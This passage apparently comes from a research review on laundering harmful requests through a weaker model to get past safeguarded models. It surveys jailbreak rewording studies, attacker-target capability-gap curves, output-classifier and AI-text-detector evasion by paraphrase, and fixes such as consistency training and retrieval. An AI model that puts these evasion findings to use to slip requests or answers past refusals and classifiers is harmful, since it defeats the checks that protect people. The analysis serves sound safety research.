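In Golchin and Wetter's tests of ten models, mean attack success on AdvBench rose from 3.86% to 87.54% once the requests no longer contained overt trigger words. This increase is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' nearly flat averages. The choice of requests or models can't explain much of the difference, because both studies drew on the same public collections and included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

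The kind of rewording explains more, since machine translation leaves in place the cues that Golchin and Wetter removed. Mishra and colleagues gave the same 15 models two sets of rewordings from the same benchmark. The models refused 65% of the harmful requests when the changes were superficial, such as slang, dialect or misspelling, but only 5% when the request came with a legitimate-sounding justification. The 5% figure is too low because the phrase list used to detect refusals missed many of them, but the same list produced both figures.

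How answers are scored can change the results just as much. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that use less common languages against three open-weight models. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by a keyword rule, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answers were useful. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that reported success can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Keyword rules can also undercount harmful answers, as did one that Zhou and colleagues tried, which labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones. But Zhou and colleagues, like Golchin and Wetter, also used capable language models to judge answers against the original aim, so crude scoring isn't the main reason their results differ.

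Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow. Zhou and colleagues took one answer per wording, with almost no randomness. Karne took eight, with more randomness, and counted a request as answered if any of the eight complied. Extra attempts raise a success rate just as they raise a label flip rate. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a shared industry test, sends every prompt to the same system in both original and altered form to limit such problems. It also warns that a single success rate may reflect only one configuration of an attack. Extra attempts don't explain Golchin and Wetter's figure, which comes from one altered version of each request.

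The reworded requests may no longer ask for the same thing as the originals. Golchin and Wetter used GPT-5.1 both to reword the requests and to judge the answers. The judge was supposed to mark an answer as safer if it no longer served the original aim, so they checked intent through the answers instead of comparing the two requests directly. They compared the judge's ratings with human ones, but a model that treats its own rewording as faithful may also tend to accept an answer to it.

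If 18% of the altered requests had lost their intent, the rate for Zhou and colleagues' indirect versions, and the judge had wrongly counted every one as a success, the true success rate would still be about 70%. The loss of intent would have to be far worse than in any of Zhou and colleagues' four forms to bring the rate near what they found.

Karne's results also suggest that making a request less blunt can greatly weaken refusals even when its intent stays the same, at least in two open models, Gemma and Qwen3-32B. Two human annotators each compared 100 sets of wordings. One judged that all versions made the same request in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. Gemma answered 2% of the blunt requests and 53% of the indirect ones. Qwen3-32B answered 482 of the 647 indirect requests, or 74%.

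Zhou and colleagues' indirect versions remain the exception, since they did not significantly increase unsafe answers. The eight attempts explain some of the contrast with Karne, and the longer answers that Karne allowed may also contribute. The quality of the rewording probably matters too. Karne had Claude Opus 5 rewrite a request again whenever two judges found that its meaning had shifted or that the wordings were too alike, and 242 of the 647 requests needed more than one attempt. Zhou and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3's versions in their averages even when the intent had changed. If the rewriter's skill accounts for much of the gap, a user with a weak unrestricted model should expect results closer to Zhou and colleagues' than to Karne's.

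## How capable the rewriting model has to be

Laundering a request requires rewording it without losing the technical details, and then someone has to interpret the answer. These tasks require different abilities, and a weak model may have only some of them.

### Understanding, preserving and translating back

Suppose the film has two captains, one on the ship and one in the coastguard. A rewriter without this information might change "the captain" to "the officer in charge", and the film service might then describe the wrong captain's fate.

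A rewriting model can understand the material and still reword it inaccurately. Nikolić and colleagues measured some of their largest losses of accuracy, up to 91%, when GPT-4o mini reworded school mathematics problems for another model, Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o mini can solve such problems, so it probably understood them. But it was rewording them to get past a refusal, which gave it a reason to depart from the original text, and a single changed number in a mathematics problem makes the answer wrong. In a related method, the researchers told the rewriter to leave the core information unchanged, and accuracy on the hardest competition problems still fell by more than 40%. Some of these losses may come from the answering model, which sometimes reasoned badly even when the question was intact.

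The user also has to translate the answer back. If the request replaced the captain with a character in a similar story, the answer will be about that character, and someone must work out which parts apply to the real film. This step can be the bottleneck because it is hard to check. The rewriter can compare its rewording with the original request, but neither it nor the user knows the correct answer, so a mistake in translating back looks just like correct information.

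How much this matters depends on how far the rewording strays from the original request. If it is a plain paraphrase, the answer needs almost no translating. Knowledgeable users can also translate the answer themselves, although they have less to gain from the stronger model. Weak models can use a stronger model's answers in at least some tasks. In the experiment described earlier, two models together wrote deliberately flawed code far more often than either did alone. No published study appears to have measured the translating step separately.

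### The capability-gap curve

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025), the largest study of how an attacker's ability affects its success, is about persuading models to comply rather than rewording as such. It tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The 22 attackers were open Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, with their safety training removed so that they wouldn't refuse to take part. The 29 targets included models from the same families and closed ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and one harmful answer was enough to count as a success.

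The researchers measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Targets with higher scores were harder to overcome, and success fell steeply once a target scored higher than the strongest attacker.

To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues defined a capability gap. If the attacker's score is *a* and the target's is *t*, both written as fractions, then

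gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

The logarithms stretch the scale near the top, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The gap is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the target is ahead. If *s* is the success rate, the typical (median) relationship across targets was

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Plotted against the gap, this is an S-shaped curve. The table applies it to an invented attacker that scores 50%.

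| Target's score | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.85 | 66% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 70% | −0.85 | 9% |
| 85% | −1.73 | 2% |

The curve predicts that an attacker of fixed ability becomes less effective with each new generation of targets. Panfilov and colleagues apply this to human testers, whom they assume would score 89.8%, and forecast that people will struggle to find weaknesses in future models with these methods. The curve also predicts that a service becomes easier to attack whenever someone releases a stronger open model, even if the service hasn't changed. A version of the curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets came close to the results for closed reasoning models.

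However, four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would suggest, and the researchers left them out when fitting the overall trend for target models. They suspect these models had unusually heavy safety training, and note that the Llama 2 models among them also refused some harmless requests. So a developer can make a model more resistant than the trend predicts, but this may make it less useful to ordinary users.

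The curve probably applies only partly to laundering, because a stage that rewords a request once cannot adjust to the target's replies, as the attackers in the study could.

Attackers' success also correlated more closely with their scores on social-science questions than on science and engineering questions. The researchers speculate that persuasion and psychological insight matter most. The curve is therefore better evidence about overcoming a model's reluctance than about keeping technical content intact.

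Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found support for the trend where the differences in ability are large. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they studied instructions planted in the data that an AI agent reads. Targets withstood the weakest attacker in 42.1% of scenarios and the strongest attacker in 23.1%. The strongest target withstood open-weight attackers in about 97% to 100% of scenarios.

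The evidence is mixed for smaller differences in capability. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports a 10% success rate for an old, small attacker. Three newer models from one family succeeded 27% to 28% of the time, although the largest of them had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models stay faithful to facts, the most successful attacker was a small model. *GPT-Red* (2026), from OpenAI, reports that an attacker of fixed ability succeeds more often when it can test more attempts on the target. Panfilov and colleagues add that training a weak model specifically to attack could make it stronger than its exam score implies, though attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

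### How much usefulness survives

The two studies of lost accuracy described earlier differ on whether stronger models lose less. Nikolić and colleagues found similar losses for most methods across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, whereas Zhu and colleagues found smaller losses in more capable Claude models.

The models differ in age and ability, which may be the whole explanation, but the studies also altered the questions differently. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and encodings that kept the question recoverable, so a more capable model could recover more of it. Some of the methods in the older study had a language model rewrite the request, and if the rewriter drops a necessary detail, even a very capable answering model can't recover it. In a laundering stage, better safeguarded models therefore wouldn't make up for a rewriter that drops such details.

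The loss also depends on the kind of task. Averaged over models, Zhu and colleagues measured a relative loss of 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary experiment with a multi-step task, a few of the methods caused an average loss of 40%. But the most capable model lost only 2% with the strongest method they tested. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a method gets an answer and how much it reduces accuracy, so a success rate can't be used as a measure of usefulness.

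### Why compliance overstates the danger

If the film service replies "The captain survives" when he drowns, it has complied with the request but given a false answer. A judge that checks only for compliance would count this as a success. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, multiplies the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with by the share of related exam questions it answers correctly. For example, 80% compliance and 50% accuracy would give 40%. In tests on Llama 3 models with their safeguards removed, this product rose with model size. The product is an estimate because the two shares come from differently worded questions.

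Rewording can also lead judges to overrate how harmful an answer is. In an example from FAR.AI, an automatic rewriter turned a request for help deceiving a doctor into a vague question about a character in a story. The judge still gave the answer a high harmfulness score, although it was of little use for deceiving a doctor. Zhou and colleagues, using a stricter judge, measured a fall in unsafe answers after rewording, and the same loss of meaning may explain part of that fall.

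*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a blind human audit of 500 answers, which shows how much the choice of automatic judge matters. For one small open model, people agreed that only 14% of the answers flagged by one judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench judge. Panfilov and colleagues also used the HarmBench judge, so their success rates may be somewhat too high, although the audit covered different attacks and a different model.

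Judges can also undercount compliance. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) compared eight judges on the same answers and found that some small open models classed compliant answers as evasive. One of them never recorded compliance in 900 answers, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time, so a judge can have a fairly high agreement rate and still fail completely to detect compliance.

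Experts can also judge whether an answer would work. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked chemistry experts to compare 120 pairs of answers and used their preferences to assess two automatic graders in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. One grader counted expected technical keywords, and the other used a strong language model to compare each answer with reference answers, step by step.

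| | Agreed with the experts | Caught planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword grader | 75% | 10.5% |
| Comparison grader | 88% | 50.9% |

Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the experts 72% of the time, so counting keywords added very little. The keyword grader also rated published, expert-checked procedures for harmless chemistry far below answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the procedures contained fewer of the expected words. The experts could tell when a small error made a whole answer useless and when it hardly mattered.

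A strong model that had reference answers missed about half of the planted mistakes. A weak unrestricted model without them would presumably miss more, so a user who relies on it may be unable to tell a working answer from a ruined one.

### A moving gap

The gap between open and closed models keeps changing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The choice of test may account for some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of 4 to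 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones.

In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A lag in months can mislead because progress is uneven. AISI notes that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps it had seen, and that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match them. If open models take as long as before to catch up, the same lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

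The best open models are also too large for most people's computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models from a year earlier or less. A rewriting model on a home computer is therefore likely to be further behind the best models than these comparisons suggest. Small paraphrasing models can also leave a detectable signature of their own.

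As the gap between the two models narrows, laundering becomes more likely to succeed, but the user has less to gain from the safeguarded model. The median curve gives a rough estimate of the combined effect. Suppose the user's own model scores 50%, and the user falls back on it whenever laundering fails. If the safeguarded model also scores 50%, laundering succeeds 31% of the time but gains nothing. If it scores 70%, a 9% chance of gaining 20 points gives an average gain of about 1.9 points. If it scores 85%, a 2% chance of gaining 35 points gives an average gain of about 0.8. On these assumptions, laundering helps the user most when the gap is moderate.

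Exam points are a crude measure of harm, and the calculation treats every successful answer as fully useful. It also averages over tasks, but someone who needs one thing that only the stronger model can provide may find even a 2% chance of getting it worth pursuing. When the gap between the models closes, laundering matters less, but no one is safer, because the user can get the same help from a model without safeguards.

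## How much output classifiers lose

Rewording a request doesn't weaken an output classifier that reads only answers, as long as the answer still states the harmful content plainly. The output classifier can therefore still block the answer when a reworded request gets past the input classifier and the model's refusals.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to stop a model from revealing secret values. A filter that compared each answer with a list of the secrets let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The filter ignored the requests, so their phrasing could not influence it. But the task was easy because the filter had a complete list of what to look for. No such list exists for harmful answers, so an output classifier has to learn from examples what they look like, and it can learn the same kinds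 of shortcuts as an input classifier.

### When the answer alone looks harmless

Rewording a request can still weaken an output classifier indirectly. A model may answer in the vocabulary of the question, so a neutral question can produce an answer without the terms that the classifier associates with harm. The meaning of an answer can also depend on the question. For example, Pinneri and Louizos tested the sentence "That's a great point, and I'm fully aligned with your thinking", which is harmful or harmless depending on the point. Llama Guard 3, which receives the request along with the answer, scored it safe after some requests and unsafe after others. A classifier that receives only the answer can't make that distinction, which is the main argument for exchange classifiers.

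The user's need for a useful answer limits both effects. The meaning of a bare agreement depends entirely on its context, but such an answer usually tells the user little. Detailed instructions tell the user much more, but they are hard to write without naming anything recognisable. The risk is probably greatest for answers in between, which are specific enough to help a user who knows the question but too general for a classifier to flag without knowing it.

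A user can go further and ask for a disguised answer, though this lowers its quality. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods that break up the request and also disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. The test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the disguise and how much from breaking up the request. Cunningham and colleagues also expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

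### Six open classifiers and paraphrased answers

Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research measured how an answer's wording affects a classifier's verdict on it. They tested a small and a large version of each of three open classifiers: Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small open model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for research on implicit hate speech. The same model then paraphrased each answer and discarded any paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning.

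Each classifier scored the safety of every answer from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counted as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original answers into three bands by score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 and above). The table shows the label flip rate in each band.

| Classifier | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
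| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, since a small change in score can move an answer across the cutoff. The flips in the first column are more worrying, because 36% to 75% of the answers that a classifier first scored confidently unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it scored safe.

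These percentages are probably based on very few answers. The paper doesn't give the number of answers in each band, but the smallest counts that match the published figures for three of the classifiers are 5 of 14, 7 of 18 and 17 of 32, though multiples of these would also match. If the band for Granite Guardian 2B held only 14 answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 61%. The confidently safe band must be far larger, because a rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 answers.

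This imbalance may explain part of the result. When nearly all answers score as safe, an answer with a very low safety score may have received it partly because of a quirk in its wording. A paraphrase removes the quirk, and the score moves back towards the typical one. Some of the original unsafe verdicts may also have been false alarms that the paraphrase corrected. The label flip rate can't distinguish these cases from harmful answers that escaped detection, because it compares a classifier's verdicts with one another and not with human labels.

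The label flip rate also isn't a miss rate, since it counts a flip when just one of several paraphrases changes the label. Some paraphrases changed the meaning. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorized people in, and the score from Llama Guard 3 8B rose from 0.21 to 0.90. When Pinneri and Louizos checked Qwen's judgements of equivalence against human ratings of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted as equivalent were. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but at that setting Qwen recognised under 7% of the genuine paraphrases.

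Other examples look like real failures. In one, an answer that called for secluding people with mental disabilities from society scored 0.26, but a version that recommended much the same thing, supposedly for everyone's benefit, scored 0.87.

It is hard to say how far this carries over to technical hazards. As with the online comments discussed earlier, a politer paraphrase of a toxic remark may be less harmful, but politer wording doesn't make dangerous instructions less harmful. A faithful paraphrase of a technical answer also has to keep its names and quantities, which should make it easier for a classifier with the relevant knowledge to recognise. And the study paraphrased the answers themselves, which a laundering stage can't do until the output classifier has checked them. Before that, the user can only reword the request and try again, hoping that the safeguarded model's answer is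 worded in a way that passes.

### Training a classifier to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to fix the problem, using the paraphrases as training data. For each set of paraphrases, they compute one target score *t* and train the classifier to give every paraphrase that score. If the current scores are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss that training reduces is their average distance from the target:

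loss = (|*p*₁ − *t*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *t*|) / *n*

This needs no human labels, but it also means that the loss doesn't measure whether an answer is harmful, so the results depend entirely on the choice of target.

Training the classifiers towards the mean score across paraphrases made them more consistent, but partly by pushing scores upwards, towards safe. Higher scores can increase consistency because a classifier that calls everything safe never changes its verdict. Some classifiers ended up with no answers in the confidently unsafe band. Scores drift upwards because a few very high ones can pull the mean above 0.5 even when most paraphrases score as unsafe, and training then raises the low scores to match.

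The *skew-aware* target is meant to prevent this. The calculation first converts each score *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. It then checks whether the middle half of the converted scores extends further above or below the median. If it extends further above, the target is the 25th percentile, near the lower cluster of scores. If it extends further below, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

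Suppose five paraphrases of one answer score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95 (invented numbers). The converted scores are −1.39, −0.85, −0.41, 2.20 and 2.94. The median, −0.41, is 0.44 above the 25th percentile but 2.60 below the 75th. The longer tail is therefore above the median, so the target is the 25th percentile.

| Target | Value | Verdict that training reinforces |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | Safe |
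| Median | 0.40 | Unsafe |
| Skew-aware | 0.30 | Unsafe |

The rule can also be more lenient than the mean. If the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the longer tail is below the median, so the target is 0.70, although the mean is 0.45. If the two low scores were correct, training would remove the only detections. The method trains a classifier to match the main cluster of its own scores, so it can't fix a blind spot that covers most wordings of an answer.

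On BeaverTails, a collection of answers with human safety labels, the skew-aware target raised accuracy on average by about 2.4% for the small classifiers and 2.8% for the large ones, in relative terms. Mean and median targets lowered it by 0.6% to 1.5%. A classifier can become more consistent and still be inaccurate. ShieldGemma 2B had the largest fall in flips of all six classifiers, but it labelled only 49% of the BeaverTails answers correctly.

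Average label flip rates fell by 45% to 81%. The last two columns of the table divide the answers at the 0.5 cutoff instead.

| Classifier | Fall in average label flip rate | Flips among answers scored unsafe | Flips among answers scored safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64% | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45% | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 46% | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
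| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 67% | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 81% | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48% | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% |

The averages are a poor guide to what changed because they give each band equal weight, although one may hold a few dozen answers and another well over a thousand. They can also fall just because answers move from one band to another. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, a correction that moves scores closer to 0.5 or further away but never across it. The correction cut the average for ShieldGemma 9B from 30% to 1% without changing any verdicts.

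Dividing the answers at 0.5 avoids this problem. By that measure, flips from unsafe to safe fell by 15% to 54%, and flips from safe to unsafe became more common in five of the six classifiers. The trained classifiers also seem to label more answers unsafe in the first place. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest counts that fit the percentages are 39 unsafe answers before training and 87 after. Some of the improvement may therefore be equivalent to using a stricter threshold. Resetting each classifier to the same false positive rate after training would have shown how much, but the study kept the cutoff at 0.5 throughout.

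Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles not used in training: Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. In the confidently unsafe band, flips fell for all six classifiers, for example from 58% to 37% for Llama Guard 3 8B. But in the confidently safe band, they rose for three classifiers, from 6% to 10% for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13% to 17% for its 1B version, and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian 8B. Granite Guardian 8B's flips also rose in the ambiguous band, from 69% to 72%. A company using these classifiers might catch more harmful answers in odd styles, but it would also block more harmless ones.

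### Restyled answers and implied harm

Output classifiers miss many harmful answers even before anyone rewords them. Five classifiers tested by Feng and colleagues caught 65% to 76% of 282 harmful answers from a public test set. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 classifiers and found that they balance misses against false alarms very differently. Letting a classifier reason before it labels an answer doesn't necessarily help. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a small classifier that outputs only a label averaged 77.3 points across several sets of answers, compared with 76.6 for a larger one that reasons first.

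*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of style because it used human labels. The researchers took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each in three ordinary styles. A human annotator then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time. Two of the styles had little effect on most of the four classifiers. The table shows the third, which had the largest effect.

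| Classifier | Harmful answers missed, of 50 | Harmless answers flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |

For the first three classifiers, misses rose while false alarms fell, so part of the change is a general shift towards "safe" that a lower threshold for flagging text could reverse. The shift can't explain the whole change, because each classifier also made more errors in total. Llama Guard 3 shifted towards "unsafe". That fits poorly with the earlier result, in which half of its confidently unsafe verdicts flipped, although the earlier test counted a flip under any paraphrase and this one counts misses in a single restyled version.

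Classifiers failed more when material was added to an answer than when the answer was reworded, as when Feng and colleagues added words of refusal. A laundering stage might trigger this by accident if a delicately worded request makes the model hedge before it complies. The weakness appears to be repairable. Feng and colleagues identified a small set of components inside each classifier that produced the shortcut and suppressed them without retraining. Across seven classifiers, the average share of harmful answers whose classification flipped fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the classifiers recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

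Classifiers have more difficulty with harm that an answer only implies. *AERIC* (2026) tested them on two collections: DiaSafety, in which the danger of a reply depends on the conversation, and Harmful Advice, in which bad advice can sound reasonable. WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.69 on DiaSafety and 0.68 on Harmful Advice, and a version of Qwen3Guard had 0.68 and 0.82. ShieldGemma was at chance on DiaSafety, and its AUROC of 0.37 on Harmful Advice means that it tended to rank harmful advice as safer than harmless advice. If the scores followed the bell curves used earlier, an AUROC of 0.69 would correspond to a detection rate of only about 5% at 1% FPR, and 0.82 to about 15%. WildGuard and ShieldGemma received the user's message as well as the reply, so supplying context isn't enough to solve the problem. Neither collection includes blunt versions of the same answers, so these results show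 that classifiers are weak on implied harm but not how much rewording reduces detection.

The only comparisons of matched wordings at a fixed false positive rate are for a related problem. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) attached harmful reasons to ordinary kitchen tasks for a robot and varied how openly each instruction stated the reason. The tasks are harmless, so a classifier has to infer the harm from context, as it would with an innocent-looking answer. At thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt instructions but only 0% to 6% of those that implied the harm.

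Human annotators recognised 82% of the implied cases, so the harm was detectable. But they also marked 10% of the harmless instructions as harmful, so their 82% isn't comparable with results at 1% FPR. When Karne and Balaji recalibrated the classifiers on harmless robot instructions, most had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions to stop more than half of the implied-harm runs. At equal FPR, people still seem to do better than the classifiers, but by much less than the first comparison suggests. The test covers only 51 reasons and five tasks.

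None of these studies tests an output classifier, at a fixed FPR, on a model's answers to requests that were only reworded. Karne's experiment produced answers suitable for such a test, and two human annotators rated at least 97% of a sample of 200 as usable responses to the original request. But the annotators judged each answer beside the original request, which a company's classifier would never receive. The result therefore shows that the answers contained harmful help, but not that a classifier would recognise it.

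Cunningham and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 0.1% of WildChat but let testers use any method. Against a system with separate input and output classifiers, the testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries, or about one in 53,000. Against a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together, they found 2 in 226,000, or one in 113,000. With so few findings, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally strong. The testers could also disguise answers and break up requests, so plain rewording should succeed less often than these figures suggest, at least against classifiers trained for a few dangerous subjects.

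A classifier with a low overall FPR can still block a larger share of legitimate questions in those same subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the input and output classifiers in the first version of Anthropic's system blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry-related questions that the model didn't refuse. That system refused 0.38% of live traffic as a whole. Lowering the threshold to catch more carefully worded answers would therefore most affect people with legitimate questions about chemistry.

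## What paraphrasing does to AI-text detectors and watermarks

Researchers have studied how paraphrasing affects the detection of AI-written text for longer, and often with better controls, than how it affects safeguards. An *AI-text detector* looks for statistical traces of machine writing, such as unusually predictable words. A *watermark* is a statistical signal that a developer places in a model's output so that a matching test can find it later. Detectors and watermark tests don't measure whether a text is harmful, so the results apply to safeguards only by analogy.

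### The 2023 paraphraser and the retrieval defence

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to reword whole paragraphs. The researchers trained it on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novel. They then used it to paraphrase passages of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) from three language models, once per passage. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human-written text.

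DetectGPT, a leading detector at the time of the test, detected 70.3% of passages from GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. After the strongest paraphrasing, it detected 4.6%. The same paraphrasing cut detection of a watermark from 100% to 57.2%. By an automatic similarity score, 94% of these paraphrases were closer to the original than the average human paraphrase, so the meaning had mostly survived.

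The other detectors caught fewer passages to begin with. OpenAI's classifier caught 21.6% before paraphrasing and 14.8% after, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Even DetectGPT caught only 14.3% of unaltered passages from a larger model, OPT-13B. DetectGPT's fall from 70.3% to 4.6% therefore shows the effect of paraphrasing where the detector worked best, on text from a model that was already old.

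Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence called *retrieval*, which doesn't look for traces of machine writing at all. The company that runs the model stores every output and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When someone submits a text for checking, the company turns it into a vector **y′** in the same way and compares it with every stored vector **y**₁ to **y**ₙ:

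score = the largest value of (**y′** · **y**ᵢ) / (|**y′**| |**y**ᵢ|)

If the score exceeds a threshold, the company concludes that its model wrote the text. An unaltered output scores 1 because it matches itself. A paraphrase scores lower, but usually still higher than text from another source.

Because the score is a text's highest similarity to any output in the database, each new output can raise the score of a human-written text. The company therefore has to raise the threshold as the database grows, and so detects fewer AI-written texts. At a fixed FPR of 1%, Krishna and colleagues found that growing the database from 1 million to 15 million outputs reduced detection of paraphrases from 98.3% to 97.3% for text modelled on books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text modelled on Wikipedia. Short texts were much harder to detect. Retrieval caught under a quarter of paraphrases when it received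 only 20 tokens, and its detection rate levelled off at about 50 tokens.

The paper's best retrieval results came from comparing words, although it presents retrieval as a comparison of meanings. The researchers tried BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and an embedding model, which is built to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. In a database of 9,000 answers from three models, BM25 caught 95.2% of the most heavily paraphrased GPT-2 XL answers and the embedding model caught 75.4%. DIPPER evidently left enough of the original words in place for a tool to identify the source without judging meaning.

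Krishna and colleagues estimated that retrieval would have required 5 terabytes of new storage a month for ChatGPT at its size in 2023, and that one search would have taken 130 seconds on a laptop. Two other problems are probably more serious than storage. A service that reveals whether a text is in the database could leak what other users' conversations contained. Retrieval also can't cover open models, because their outputs never reach the developer, so it can't recognise the work of a laundering stage.

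### Why AUROC can rise while detection falls

The same paraphraser has a different effect on newer detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine of them on 720 machine-written and 1,440 human-written documents from the public RAID collection. They used half of the unaltered human documents to set each detector's threshold, so that it flagged 1% of them, and measured everything on the other half.

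Most earlier studies paraphrased the machine text and compared it with untouched human text. Shill and Nandi call this one-sided testing and object that people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and paraphrasers. Their main change to the usual method was a two-sided test, in which both kinds of text are altered in the same way. The table shows how paraphrasing with DIPPER affected each detector.

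| Detector | AUROC, nothing altered | AUROC, machine text paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | Detection at 1% FPR | Paraphrased human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74% → 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 69% → 59% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 58% → 53% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 38% → 26% | 7% |
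| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 41% → 18% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 21% → 6% | 0% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 23% → 7% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 24% → 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23% → 19% | 7% |

Paraphrasing the machine text raised AUROC for five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught less of it at a 1% false positive rate. The two metrics diverged most clearly for Binoculars, which checks how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Its AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%, and both changes were statistically significant.

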